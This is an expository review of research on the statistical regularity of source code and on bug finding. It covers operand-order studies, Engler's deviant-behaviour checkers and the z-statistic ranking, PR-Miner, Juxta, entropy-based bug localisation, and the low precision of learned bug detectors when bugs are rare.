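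Researchers trained a model of six-token sequences on about 118 million tokens of popular Java projects, then automatically rewrote expressions from other projects. They swapped the two sides of additions and multiplications, and reversed comparisons, so that `a <= b` became `b >= a`. They also added or removed parentheses that did not affect the result, and exchanged the names of variables within a method.

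Across about 20,800 arithmetic swaps, the model assigned the tokens of the original about 1.7 times the probability of those in the rewritten version, a difference of 0.75 bits per token. The difference was about 1.2 bits for reversed comparisons, and about 1.7 bits in a smaller experiment on Python. Adding a cache of nearby code raised the difference for arithmetic swaps to about 3 bits, so programmers are even more consistent within their own files than across projects. Only removing parentheses made no significant difference, although a neural model gave the originals higher probability there too.

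Both versions are grammatical and make the program do the same thing, so neither grammar nor behavior can explain these differences. The researchers also searched the projects for style guides that might explain them, and found almost nothing about the changes they had made. One project required `null`, the empty value, to come second in a comparison, and a few gave loose advice about parentheses. Most of the guides dealt with names and spacing.

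Casalnuovo and colleagues then surveyed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants had to correctly answer three questions about a piece of Java code. The sixty people who finished the survey had a median of 4.5 years of Java experience. Each saw 80 pairs of lines with the same meaning, drawn from a set of 160, and chose the line they preferred in each pair. One pair was `new byte[10 + length]` and `new byte[length + 10]`.

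Participants chose the line that the model found more probable 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers took a majority vote on each pair, the figures were:

| Change | Pairs on which the majority agreed with the model |
|---|---|
| Reversing a comparison | 80% |
| Removing parentheses | 67.5% |
| Swapping arithmetic operands | 65% |
| Adding parentheses | 50% |

The effect is real but modest, and it may be weaker for ordinary code, because the researchers had picked pairs for which the model's preference was especially strong. Participants also tended to favour extra parentheses whether or not the model did, presumably because parentheses make the order of calculation visible. So people want clarity as well as familiarity, and here the clearer line was not always the more familiar one. The survey recorded which line people preferred, and the researchers left it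 to later work to test whether people also understood that line faster.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Programmers may write `i + 1` because they find it clearer, or it may seem clearer to them because everyone writes it that way. Casalnuovo and colleagues take as a model research on English phrases such as "bread and butter", which found that people's preferred word order depends partly on general rules but much more on how often they have met the phrase. If code works the same way, a slight initial preference, or even an accident, could become a convention that each new programmer learns and passes on.

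### Repetition with a purpose

Idioms matter more for understanding what a program does than small choices such as the order of operands in an addition. An idiom is a code fragment that recurs across programs and serves one recognisable purpose, such as visiting every item in a list, or opening a file, reading it and closing it. A programmer who knows the idiom recognises the purpose without tracing each step.

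In *Mining Idioms from Source Code*, Allamanis and Sutton (2014) searched automatically for idioms. According to Casalnuovo and colleagues, they found pieces of syntax that recur across programs with the same meaning. This is evidence that repeated code can reveal what a program is for, unlike brackets and semicolons, which recur just as reliably. Shared idioms may also explain many of the short forms that Gabel and Su found in unrelated projects.

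Calls to shared libraries, which specify what the machine should do, are a similar case. Rahman and colleagues were the researchers most sceptical about the repetitiveness of code, but they expected these calls to be more regular than code in general, because a programmer opens and closes a file in the same way whatever the program is for. When they kept only the parts of the code that use Java's standard library, its entropy fell well below that of English, which indicates strong repetition.

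Rahman turned Java programs into small graphs that show how the steps of a program depend on one another. Four listings that step through a table of keys and values, for example, reduced to a single graph. The most common 20% of graphs accounted for about 81% of all uses, and the graphs were much more repetitive than token sequences from the same code. This regularity is closer to what program analysis examines than regularity in punctuation is.

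### Effort and understanding

Most of these causes come from the limits of human effort and the need to be understood. Language designers keep grammar simple partly so that people can learn it, and partly so that compilers can process it quickly. Copying a fragment or an answer from Stack Overflow saves the writer work, and familiar forms make the code easier to read, including for the writer a year later. The evidence for these motives is mostly indirect, and Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu call their own results consistent with the theory but not conclusive. If the theory is right, the regularity of code depends on people writing it for other people to read. Whether training puts any comparable pressure on a neural network's weights is a separate question.

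## Finding bugs as contradictions and exceptions

Large systems depend on many unwritten rules. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, these include which functions can fail, so that callers have to check their results, and which locks protect which variables. A tool that lacks these rules cannot find violations of them.

Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, thought this was the biggest obstacle to finding bugs, bigger than the lack of sophisticated analysis. Their earlier tool could check such rules, but someone had to find each rule by hand and repeat the search for every new release. They therefore tried to extract the rules from the code itself. If two pieces of code rest on contradictory assumptions, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If code does something one way in a thousand places and another way in one place, the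 exception is probably a mistake.

### Templates and beliefs

The researchers still supply the general form of each rule, which they call a template. One template is "<a> must be paired with <b>". The tool fills the bracketed slots with names from the code, which might be `lock` and `unlock` in one system and `open` and `close` in another. The researchers wrote six checkers based on such templates. Most of their checkers are 50 to 200 lines long, and they run inside a modified C compiler that follows each path through each function.

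To fill the slots, the tool collects beliefs, which are facts the code implies its programmer took to be true. A MUST belief is one the programmer certainly holds. Someone who divides by *z* must believe *z* is not zero, and someone who frees a block of memory must believe the program will not use it again. A MAY belief is inferred from a pattern that could be a coincidence. If a call to *a* comes before a call to *b*, the programmer may think the two belong together, or may just have needed both.

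### Contradictions between MUST beliefs

The simplest checker looks for misuse of null pointers, which hold no valid address. A program that follows one usually crashes. Engler and colleagues found code in a Linux device driver that amounts to this:

```
if (card == NULL)
    print_error(card->number);
```

The programmer wanted to print a helpful message when `card` was null, but the message itself follows `card`. The tool detects this by keeping a belief set for every pointer. The set can be empty (nothing known), {null}, {not null}, or {null, not null} (it could be either). Two kinds of action matter:

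| Action | Error if the belief set | Belief set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the pointer | contains "null" | {not null} |
| Compare the pointer with null | is exactly {null} or exactly {not null} | {null} on the branch where it is null, {not null} on the other |

All other statements leave the set unchanged. Where two branches meet, the tool takes the union of their sets. In the example, the comparison leaves `card` with the set {null} inside the `if`, and the next line dereferences `card`, which is a contradiction.

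The rule about comparisons assumes that programmers don't write pointless checks. In another Linux driver, a function follows the pointer `tty` on its first line and a few lines later tests whether `tty` is null. The first line sets the belief to {not null}, but the test makes sense only if `tty` could be null or not null. Either `tty` can be null and the first line can crash the machine, or it can't and the test is useless. The tool doesn't have to determine which, because something is wrong in both cases.

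The tool can also apply beliefs from one function to others. If several functions fill the same role, such as the "write" operations of different devices, it can require all of them to treat their inputs alike, so that one correct function helps to check the others.

This matters for a security rule in operating systems. A kernel must not directly follow a pointer (a memory address) that an ordinary program has given it, since a malicious program could use that to crash the machine or take control. The kernel has to use special copying routines instead. Device drivers had no consistent way of naming these dangerous pointers, so nobody could list them by hand, and the checker infers the list from the code. If the code passes a pointer to a special routine, the programmer must believe that it is dangerous, and if the code follows the pointer directly, the programmer must believe that it is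 safe. The checker reports an error when the code treats the same pointer both ways.

| Checker | Errors found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer found to be null, then followed | 79 | 26 |
| Pointer followed, then checked for null | 102 | 4 |
| Check whose answer is already known | 24 | 10 |
| Dangerous user pointer followed directly | 35 | 19 |

The three null-pointer checkers ran on one version of Linux. The user-pointer checker ran on versions of Linux and on the OpenBSD operating system, and all 35 errors it found led to patches. Redundant checks can show where a programmer was confused, even though they don't crash anything. In two cases the code requested two resources, then checked the first one twice, leaving the second unchecked.

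Almost all the false positives in the null-pointer checkers came from macros, which are named pieces of code that the compiler pastes in wherever the name is used. A macro may check for null because only some of the places that use it need the check, so the check isn't evidence that the pointer in a particular place could be null. The researchers also had to choose how far apart two contradictory lines could be before the second counted as sensible caution. They arbitrarily set the limit at about ten lines.

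These checkers need only two pieces of code that contradict each other, and don't count which is more common, so the repetitiveness of code plays little part in their results. They depend on programmers meaning something by each line. Statistical regularity alone does not explain the 240 errors in the table, which are more than half of the 435 in the paper's three main tables of results.

### Counting MAY beliefs

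A tool has to count cases when the evidence could be a coincidence. A lock lets only one part of a program at a time use some shared data. To find variables that a program uses without holding the right lock, a tool must first know which lock protects which variable. Using a variable while holding a lock doesn't show that the lock protects it, because a programmer can harmlessly use a variable that doesn't need the lock while holding it.

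Engler and colleagues illustrate this with an invented program that has a lock *l* and two shared variables, *a* and *b*. The checker first works out where the program holds the lock. The lock must be held after `lock(l)` and before `unlock(l)`, so when one function calls `unlock(l)` without ever calling `lock(l)`, the checker infers that the function starts with the lock held. By this count, the program uses *a* four times, three of them with the lock held, and *b* three times, only one with the lock held.

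The checker now treats both "*l* protects *a*" and "*l* protects *b*" as certain and reports every violation. This gives one error for *a* and two for *b*. The error for *a* looks real, since most of the code follows the rule. The errors for *b* seem to come from a rule that doesn't exist.

One function takes the lock *l*, changes *a* and releases the lock, touching nothing else. A lock that protects nothing would be pointless, so the programmer must believe that *l* protects *a*. The checker can therefore treat this as a MUST belief without counting.

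### The ranking statistic

To put errors in order, Engler and colleagues use the z statistic for proportions. If the tool checked a belief *n* times and the code obeyed it *e* times, then

*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *p*₀ is the proportion expected by default, which they usually set to 0.9. The numerator is the observed proportion minus the expected one. The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference in a sample of *n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. So *z* is how many of these typical differences the observed proportion lies above or below *p*₀.

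For 999 cases out of 1,000, the numerator is 0.999 − 0.9 = 0.099. The denominator is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.0095, so *z* is about 10.4. The values for other cases are as follows.

| Cases that obey the belief | Proportion | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 10.4 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 5.3 |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 1.7 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| 3 of 4 (variable *a*) | 75% | −1.0 |
| 1 of 3 (variable *b*) | 33% | −3.3 |

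The statistic depends on both consistency and quantity, so 950 of 1,000 ranks above 95 of 100. The score for *a* is negative because 75% is below the expected 90%, but *a* still ranks above *b*.

These scores are not probabilities that a belief is true. The formula treats each case as an independent sample, although programmers often copy code, and 0.9 is a convention rather than a measurement. Neither problem does much harm as long as the scores are used only to sort reports.

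At first the researchers chose a threshold for *z*, accepted every belief above it as a rule, and put all the violations in one pile. A low threshold gave them too many false positives, and a high one left nothing interesting. Suppose the threshold is 1. The belief that holds in 95 of 100 cases then adds five reports to the pile, and the one that holds in 999 of 1,000 adds one. Someone who opens one of these six reports at random has only a one in six chance of starting with the violation of the stronger belief.

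Engler and colleagues then ranked the errors instead, by the score of the belief each error violates. The person reading the reports starts at the top and stops when too many are false, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. They say this change made a notable difference.

The same counts can also support the opposite rule. If callers check a function's result in only 2 of 200 cases, the rule that the result needs no check holds in the other 198 and scores 4.2. The two checks are then the exceptions, and may mean that somebody misunderstood the function. In one commercial system, four places checked whether a routine had failed, although the routine never returned at all. An early version could fail, and later programmers had copied the old checks.

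### Names as unwritten specifications

The number of possible rules is enormous, and most are nonsense. To find functions that free memory, for instance, the checker initially treats every function as freeing everything its callers pass to it. If programs rarely use a value after passing it to a certain function, that function may free memory. Testing every combination took too much computation, so the researchers kept only functions with names containing strings such as "free" or "dealloc". For paired functions, they gave extra weight to names containing "lock", "unlock", "acquire" or "release".

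Engler and colleagues call such clues latent specifications. These clues include conventions for reporting failure, such as returning a null pointer or a negative number, and calls to `panic`, which deliberately crashes the machine. Code often checks for an "impossible" null pointer, calls `panic` if it finds one, and then follows the pointer. The crash stops the code from following a null pointer, and a 16-line addition that ignores such paths removed hundreds of false positives.

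Names don't affect what a program computes, but they are evidence of what the programmer meant it to compute, and many bugs are differences between what the program does and what the programmer meant. Programmers choose names to help other people read the code, so a bug finder that uses names benefits from the habits described in the previous section.

### Functions whose callers forget to check

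The largest statistical result came from a checker for functions that can fail. It treats every function as if it can fail, counts how often callers check each one's result, and ranks the unchecked calls. It found 195 errors in Linux and OpenBSD, with 37 false positives, and 116 of the errors involved functions that the researchers had not known could fail. The researchers had already searched earlier versions of both systems and reported what they found, so developers had fixed many of the easy cases.

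One of the worst errors was of a type nobody had thought to look for. The Linux function `seg_alloc` returned a valid pointer on success and an error number encoded as a pointer on failure, so callers had to check the result with a special test, `IS_ERR`. One caller checked for null instead. The error number passed this check, and the kernel would have written to whatever memory it pointed to.

The checker found this indirectly. It inferred from the mistaken null check that `seg_alloc` could return null, so it flagged a different caller, which was correct. The researchers discovered the real error while investigating that false alarm. They then wrote another checker for misuse of `IS_ERR`, which found five errors and raised six false alarms across 295 call sites.

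The researchers also looked for code that uses memory after freeing it, and for code that calls only one of two functions that should be paired. The paper gives the same counts for both checks, 23 errors and 11 false positives, which may be a coincidence or a mistake. The researchers judged the reports themselves and warn that they are not kernel developers, but they sent almost all the bugs to the systems' maintainers.

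### Rules with many parts

Templates limit a checker to the kinds of rule that somebody thought of. *PR-Miner* (Li and Zhou, 2005) removed this limit with a method that shops use to find products that customers often buy together. It turns each function in a program into a set of the things the function mentions, such as the functions it calls, the types of its variables and the fields it uses. It then searches for combinations that occur in many functions.

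For example, setting up a type of storage device in Linux takes three steps, called *alloc*, *add* and *scan* here. They occur together, along with a certain data type, in 27 functions. Two other functions contain *alloc* and *add* but not *scan*. The rule "a function with *alloc* and *add* also has *scan*" therefore has a support of 27 and a confidence of 27/29, or 93%. The rule "a function with *add* also has the others" has a confidence of only 27/37, or 73%, because 37 functions contain *add*. PR-Miner keeps rules with a support of at least 15 and a confidence of at least 90%, so it keeps the first rule and reports the two functions without *scan*. Li and Zhou say both are real defects.

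PR-Miner extracted 32,283 rules from about three million lines of Linux in less than a minute. Only 14% of them had two elements, the size that a template for paired functions can express, and 9% had more than ten. These rules are much better evidence of regularity than predictable brackets, because they describe which operations belong together.

The results for finding bugs were weaker. The table gives Li and Zhou's verdicts on the 60 highest-ranked violations in each program, or on all violations if there were fewer than 60.

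| Program | Bugs | Correct, but useful for documenting a function | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| PostgreSQL (a database) | 6 | 9 | 45 |
| Apache (a web server) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

An exception to a very strong pattern may be correct code with a different job. In Linux, the rule that a function which changes certain fields of a network buffer should also free the buffer held in 480 of 481 cases. The exception, `skb_clone`, is correct and leaves freeing the buffer to its caller. It would score about 7.2 by the formula of Engler and colleagues, higher than most of the examples above.

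PR-Miner also loses information by treating a function as a set of elements. If a function obeys a rule on one path and breaks it on another, the set still contains every element the rule requires, so PR-Miner misses the violation. The checkers of Engler and colleagues follow each path separately and can catch such errors, but only for rules that fit their templates.

### Functions that appear once or twice

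Counting works badly for rarely called functions. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) studied five programs in which a little over half of all functions had at most two relevant calls. With so few calls, *z* isn't very informative. It is 0.3 if the code checks the result of a function's only call, and −1.9 if it checks the result of one call out of two.

Kremenek and colleagues got around this by using evidence about one function as evidence about others. They wanted to know which functions hand over a resource that somebody must later release, and which take it back. Consider a program that opens a file with `fopen`, reads it with `fread` and closes it with `fclose`. Suppose a tool knows nothing about these functions. `fopen` may or may not hand over a resource, and `fread` and `fclose` may or may not each take it back, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations.

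The method scores each combination by multiplying several rough guesses. A combination that makes the code correct gets 0.9, and one that makes it a bug gets 0.1, because programs are usually right. A further guess of 0.8 against 0.2 favors the idea that `fopen` hands something over. Without it, the method could settle on the useless theory that no function ever hands over anything. Finally, a guess of 0.3 against 0.7 counts against each claim that a function takes a resource back. Dividing each product by the total gives probabilities:

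| `fopen` hands over | `fread` takes back | `fclose` takes back | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.151 | 48% |
| no | no | no | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.088 | 28% |
| yes | no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.039 | 13% |
| the other five combinations | | | 0.034 in total | 11% |

The correct combination is already the most likely after three lines of code. Adding the rows gives a probability of about 0.7 that `fopen` hands over a resource, but only 0.52 that `fclose` takes one back. If another part of the program passes the result of `fdopen` to `fclose`, evidence about `fopen` raises the probability that `fclose` takes back a resource, which in turn raises the probability that `fdopen` hands one over. Names can add further factors.

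On four of the five programs, the method classified 80% to 90% of a random sample of functions correctly. When the researchers cut the links between calls, accuracy fell, especially for large programs. The hardest program was Linux, where the method found 70% of the functions that hand over resources but also wrongly included 30% of those that don't. One difficulty was again `IS_ERR`-style pointers, which do not fit the theory of ownership. The method can mark functions that fit the theory badly, and it gave the pointer test a 99% probability of being one, so the researchers knew to handle it separately.

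### Comparing whole implementations

A single program may contain too few examples of a rule, but many other programs may do the same job. Linux has more than 50 file systems, which are different ways of organising files on a disk, and all provide the same operations, such as opening and renaming a file. *Cross-checking Semantic Correctness* (Min, Kashyap and colleagues, 2015) introduces Juxta, a tool that compares these file systems.

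Juxta follows the paths through each file system's version of an operation. For each path, it records the conditions for taking it, what it changes, which functions it calls and what it returns. It then groups paths by what they return. For example, all the paths on which renaming a file fails with "permission denied" should have similar conditions. This lets Juxta compare code that looks quite different. Its database for 54 file systems held eight million paths.

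One of the two ways Juxta measures deviance is by comparing ranges of values. Suppose two file systems reject a rename when a flag says "read only", and a third rejects it when the flag says "write only". Averaging the three gives "read only" a weight of 2/3 and "write only" 1/3. Each of the first two file systems differs from the average by 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the third differs by 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, so Juxta ranks the third first.

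Juxta uses entropy, the average number of bits of surprise, to compare how often alternatives occur. When file systems request memory while writing a file, they should use an option that avoids a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. In an example that Min and colleagues give, code uses this option 98 times and another option twice. The entropy is

−0.98 × log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 × log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits.

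A 60–40 split gives 0.97 bits and suggests that both options are acceptable. With no exceptions, the entropy is 0 and there is nothing to report. Low but non-zero entropies therefore rank first. Unlike *z*, entropy depends only on the proportions, so 2 exceptions in 100 cases give the same entropy as 20 in 1,000.

Juxta produced 2,382 reports. Min and colleagues checked 710 by hand and found 118 new bugs, which had been in the code for 6.2 years on average. One file system, OCFS2, lacked a check for administrator rights that other file systems had. The success rate varied with the kind of report, from 47 bugs in 100 reports for error handling to 2 in 150 for return codes.

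The researchers also tested how many bugs Juxta misses by putting 21 known bugs back into the kernel. It found 19, which is encouraging, though known bugs may be easier to find than unknown ones. Developers rejected 24 of the researchers' patches because the unusual code was intentional.

The method requires many implementations of one specification, and they should be reasonably independent. Two of the file systems that supported the OCFS2 finding, ext2 and ext4, are generations of the same system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated systems. Agreement between trained neural networks that share an ancestor would be weaker evidence for the same reason.

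### Missing checks and written-out checkers

Another way to get more examples is to look outside the program. Thummalapenta and Xie (2007), in *NEGWeb*, used billions of lines of open-source code to learn which conditions programmers should check around library calls, then searched for missing checks. Crix (2019) instead looked for missing checks by comparing how similar pieces of code within the Linux kernel treat the same kind of critical value.

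Other tools start from a few chosen examples instead of from what most code does. *Synthesizing Code Quality Rules from Examples* (Garg and Sengamedu, 2022) generated more than 30 rules for Java code this way. Amazon used them in its automatic code reviewer, and developers' feedback during live reviews indicated that more than 75% of the warnings were right. KNighter (2025) gives a language model past bug fixes and has it write a checker for similar bugs. A language model can also flag code without any explicit rule, because it assigns the code a low probability.

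A bug fix is evidence that somebody found the original code to be wrong, so a single fix can justify a rule even if most existing code breaks it. Generalising correctly from one example is difficult, because a rule that is too narrow finds only the bug already fixed, and one that is too broad produces false alarms.

### Coverity and the users of bug finders

Engler and three of his co-authors on the 2001 paper later helped found Coverity, which sold a static analysis tool to companies. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), they and six colleagues described what happened when ordinary developers used it. Too many false positives led people to ignore the tool, even when its warnings were correct. Users also dismissed real errors as false when they could not understand the explanation. When Coverity had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it usually chose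 fewer false alarms.

In research, a patient reader goes through the reports in order and stops when they get bad, so a tool can be valuable even if only one report in six is a new bug. Busy developers at a company may stop trusting the same list before they reach the first real bug. Practical tools therefore tend to report only the clearest contradictions and the most extreme exceptions, which makes them look more precise and hides how many bugs they miss.

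Missing rules remained a problem for commercial tools too. Kremenek and colleagues used the roles their method inferred to quickly find missing and incorrect entries in a specification that Coverity's product used.

### When most of the code is wrong

Methods that count cases assume that most cases are correct. Engler and colleagues write that "programmers are usually right," and Li and Zhou assume that developers have tested the software and that it runs correctly most of the time. The assumption is reasonable for a widely used operating system, where a mistake in most calls to a common function would probably have caused visible failures. It is less reasonable for mistakes that rarely cause failures, such as security holes that matter only when someone attacks.

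Copying weakens the assumption even in good software. Engler and colleagues found the same mistaken null check in twenty places and the same missing lock release in five drivers. If 95 pieces of code obey a rule and one breaks it, the violation scores 2.9. If programmers paste the mistake into nine more places, the rule holds in only 95 of 105 cases and the score drops to 0.2, so the bug ranks lower as it becomes more common. Li and Zhou suggest detecting copied code and counting each group of copies as one case. Copying doesn't hide contradictions between MUST beliefs, since each copy contradicts itself.

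If the majority is wrong, the ranking is reversed. Suppose 1,000 places call a function that can fail and only 30 check the result. The rule "callers must check" scores about −92, so the 970 errors end up at the bottom. The opposite rule, "callers need not check", scores 7.4, so the tool reports the 30 careful callers as suspicious. A person reading one of those reports might still recognise the real error, because the disagreement is visible. If none of the 1,000 callers checks the result, there is no exception to rank or contradiction to notice, so the tool reports nothing.

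## Using improbability to find bugs

Rule miners report code that breaks a rule, while a language model can flag any token to which it gives a very low probability. The two methods are close, as PR-Miner's storage-device rule shows. A model reading the three steps in order would give *scan* a probability of about 27/29 after *alloc* and *add*, which is also the rule's confidence. The usual continuation would have a surprisal of 0.1 bits and any other at least 3.9 bits, so the two functions that PR-Miner reports would also be improbable under the model.

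A model also uses patterns too weak for PR-Miner to keep, but it doesn't explain its warnings. High surprise has two different causes. If any of 500 names would fit equally well at some point in the code, each has a surprise of about 9 bits, and none is suspicious. If one token follows in 499 cases out of 500, the exception also has a surprise of about 9 bits, but it is worth checking. Subtracting the average surprise at that point separates the two cases, because the average is about 9 bits in the first and 0.02 bits in the second.

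Bugram, an early bug finder of this kind, estimates the probabilities of token sequences with an n-gram model and marks the least probable ones as likely bugs (*FLAG*, 2023). Wang and colleagues, who built it, found that three-token models worked best, according to *On the Applicability of Language Models to Block-Based Programs* (2023).

### Buggy lines and their fixes

Ray and colleagues used ten open-source Java projects, including the search library Lucene and the network framework Netty, to test whether bugs are improbable. The published study (2016) covers 7,139 bug fixes. Their 2015 preprint covers 8,296 fixes over longer periods and gives similar results. The figures here come from the published version unless otherwise stated.

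The researchers found bug fixes by searching developers' notes on each change for words such as "bug", "error" and "fix". They checked 300 changes by hand and found that this method had classified 96% of them correctly. If a fix deleted or changed a line, they counted that line as buggy and traced it back through the project's history. They could then identify the lines in earlier monthly snapshots that were faulty but not yet fixed.

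They measured entropy with the cache model described earlier. They trained it on all the other files in the same snapshot and built its cache from the file under test. The model scored each token from the tokens before it and again from the tokens after it. A line's entropy is the average over its tokens.

Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits and other lines 5.34. With so many lines, chance cannot explain the difference, but it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the entropies followed a normal distribution, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random correct one about 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The difference was larger for small fixes:

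| Largest fix counted (lines deleted) | Share of all fixes | Buggy lines above other lines (bits) | Drop after the fix (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.95–2.00 | 1.58–1.67 |
| 7 | 44% | 1.15–1.17 | 0.98–1.04 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.81–0.83 | 0.62–0.68 |
| 100 | 81% | 0.55–0.57 | 0.36–0.41 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.86–0.87 | 0.69–0.74 |

Ray and colleagues suggest that developers often mix unrelated edits into large fixes, so many lines labelled buggy in those fixes are correct. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gap widens again in the last row, which adds the largest fixes.

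A fix in Lucene shows how entropy can reveal a bug. The original code created a directory without checking whether the operation had succeeded, and the line had an entropy of 9.21 bits. The corrected code checked the result, as programmers usually do, and had an entropy of 5.34 bits. Engler and colleagues needed a special template to find unchecked results, but the language model had no rule about results or checks. In Netty, a line called `setSuccess` where the rest of the file called `trySuccess` in the same situation, and changing the name lowered the entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits.

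Hindle and colleagues had called it a leap of faith that a program's deeper properties show on its surface. Ray's results give this some support, since most of these bugs concern what the code does and the model saw only tokens. Ray and colleagues also found a similar gap in three C and C++ projects, of 0.87 to 1.16 bits for fixes of up to 15 lines. But the link is weak, with only a 57% chance of ordering two lines correctly.

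### Reading the most surprising lines first

A developer who wants to use entropy needs an order in which to read the code, and raw entropy gives a poor one. A line that declares a new class is surprising because it contains a new name, and the first line of a `for` loop is usually predictable. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line with others of the same syntactic type:

*z* = (entropy of the line − mean entropy for its type) / standard deviation for its type

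This is a rough version of the subtraction described above. They then multiplied *z* by a weight based on how often lines of that type had been buggy in earlier snapshots. Suppose a class declaration has an entropy of 9 bits, and declarations average 8 with a standard deviation of 2. A `for` line has 5 bits, and such lines average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The *z* scores are 0.5 for the declaration and 2 for the `for` line, so the `for` line ranks higher despite its lower raw entropy. If `for` lines had also been buggy three times as often, the ratio between the two scores would triple, from 4 to 12.

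To measure the benefit, the researchers plotted the share of bugs found against the share of lines read, starting from the top of the ranking. The area under this curve is larger when the reader finds more bugs per line and finds them earlier. Reading 5% of the code at random gives an area of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125. For fixes of up to seven lines, the corrected entropy scores gave about 0.0024, roughly what a reader would get by steadily finding 10% of the bugs in the first 5% of the lines.

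This result depends on how one counts a bug that covers several lines. The researchers could either give credit in proportion to the lines found, or count the whole bug as found once the reader reached any one of its lines. These are the gains over random reading at 5% of the code:

| Largest fix counted (lines) | Credit in proportion to lines found | Credit for the whole bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 113% | 123% |
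| 7 | 93% | 65% |
| 14 | 88% | 47% |
| No limit | 77% | −0.2% |

A large bug covers so many lines that random reading soon hits one of them. With full credit and no limit on bug size, entropy therefore had no advantage over random reading at this budget. It is most useful for finding small, local mistakes.

The study also compared entropy with two popular bug finders for Java, PMD and FindBugs, which mainly look for known patterns. The test used releases of five of the projects and the bugs reported after each release. To simulate a developer using PMD, the researchers ordered the lines with warnings by PMD's priorities, breaking ties at random. Ranking lines by entropy found about as many bugs per line inspected as either tool. It did slightly better with proportional credit and the largest fixes excluded, but otherwise there was no significant difference. Keeping PMD's priorities but sorting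 by entropy within each priority level worked significantly better than PMD alone, and about as well as entropy alone.

PMD was a weak baseline, however. It produced 140,000 to 192,000 warnings for each release of the database Derby, about one for every three lines, although each release had only 89 to 147 known bugs. The comparison also favoured PMD and FindBugs in one respect, because they got credit for any warning on a buggy line, even if the warning was about something else. But their warnings describe a problem, while entropy only marks a line as odd. No developers took part, so the study doesn't show whether a person looking at a surprising line would recognise the bug.

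### Detectors trained on inserted bugs

A language model learns from code that programmers wrote, without labels showing which parts are wrong. Researchers can instead train a classifier to tell correct code from faulty code, but *DeepMutants* (2021) notes that this may require a huge number of examples of both. Correct code is plentiful but labelled bugs are scarce, so researchers make their own by introducing errors into correct code.

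Pradel and Sen (2018), in *DeepBugs*, trained three bug detectors for JavaScript, one each for function arguments in the wrong order, wrong operators (such as `<<` for `<`), and wrong operands. The tool creates faulty training examples of the first kind by swapping the arguments of existing calls. The detectors rely heavily on names. DeepBugs turns each name into a list of numbers, and names that programmers use in similar places, such as `length` and `count`, get similar lists. DeepBugs found the bug `2%i==0` in a loop that was supposed to treat even-numbered items differently. The programmer meant `i%2==0`, which a human reader can guess because `i` is the usual name for a counter.

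The detectors classified 89% to 95% of examples correctly when half of the examples contained inserted bugs. Pradel and Sen then ran them on 50,000 unmodified files and read the 50 highest-ranked warnings from each of the three detectors. Of these 150 warnings, 95 pointed to bugs and 7 to poor but working code. Counting both as correct gives the often-quoted precision (the share of warnings that are right) of 68%. But the detectors raised 116,941 warnings at the default threshold, one for every 196 lines, so the 68% applies only to about the top thousandth of them.

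*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) presents BugLab, a system for Python that tries to insert harder bugs. BugLab trains two networks against each other. One chooses which bug to insert, and the other has to locate it and choose the repair. The bugs are wrong variables, swapped arguments, wrong operators and wrong constants, such as 1 instead of 0.

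On randomly inserted bugs, the best version of BugLab got both the location and the repair right in 70% of cases. On 2,374 real bugs from the history of Python packages, it got both right in 26%. The researchers also examined 1,000 of its warnings on popular packages, and only 19 were real bugs. Many false alarms concerned constants for which several values are reasonable, such as the number of times to retry a network request. Some of the proposed repairs would not have changed what the code does. For example, BugLab proposed changing `x.find(y) <= -1` to `x.find(y) == -1`, but `find` never returns a number below −1.

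### Why accurate detectors give mostly false alarms

A detector can be accurate on test examples and still be wrong in almost all of its warnings, because faulty lines are rare. Suppose one line in 1,000 is faulty. The detector flags 95% of faulty lines (its sensitivity) and 5% of correct ones (its false-alarm rate). In 100,000 lines, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
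| Faulty lines | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct lines | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 warnings are right, or 1.9%. In general,

odds that a warning is right = (faulty lines / correct lines) × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

which here is 1/999 × 95/5 = 19/999. On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and correct lines, the first fraction is 1 and the odds are 19 to 1, so the same detector has a precision of 95%.

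Catching every faulty line would raise the precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A practical bug finder therefore must flag almost no correct code, even if it misses many bugs as a result.

One faulty line in 1,000 is realistic. In the preprint of their study, Ray and colleagues compared 88,058 buggy lines with 58.4 million unchanged ones, or about one buggy line for every 660 unchanged. Even with a precision of 2%, a reader in the example who checks only the flagged lines finds 95% of the faults in about 5% of the code. A ranking by entropy can therefore save effort although most lines near the top are correct, but users who want each warning to be right will still reject it.

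### Real bugs and inserted bugs

In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) separated the effect of bugs being rare from the effect of training on artificial bugs. They took a neural model of Python code and trained it to recognise wrong variables, using equal numbers of correct functions and functions with inserted bugs. It was nearly perfect on a test set of the same kind. When they replaced the inserted bugs with real ones, its precision fell by 7% and its recall (the share of bugs that it found) by 56%. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, its precision was 3%.

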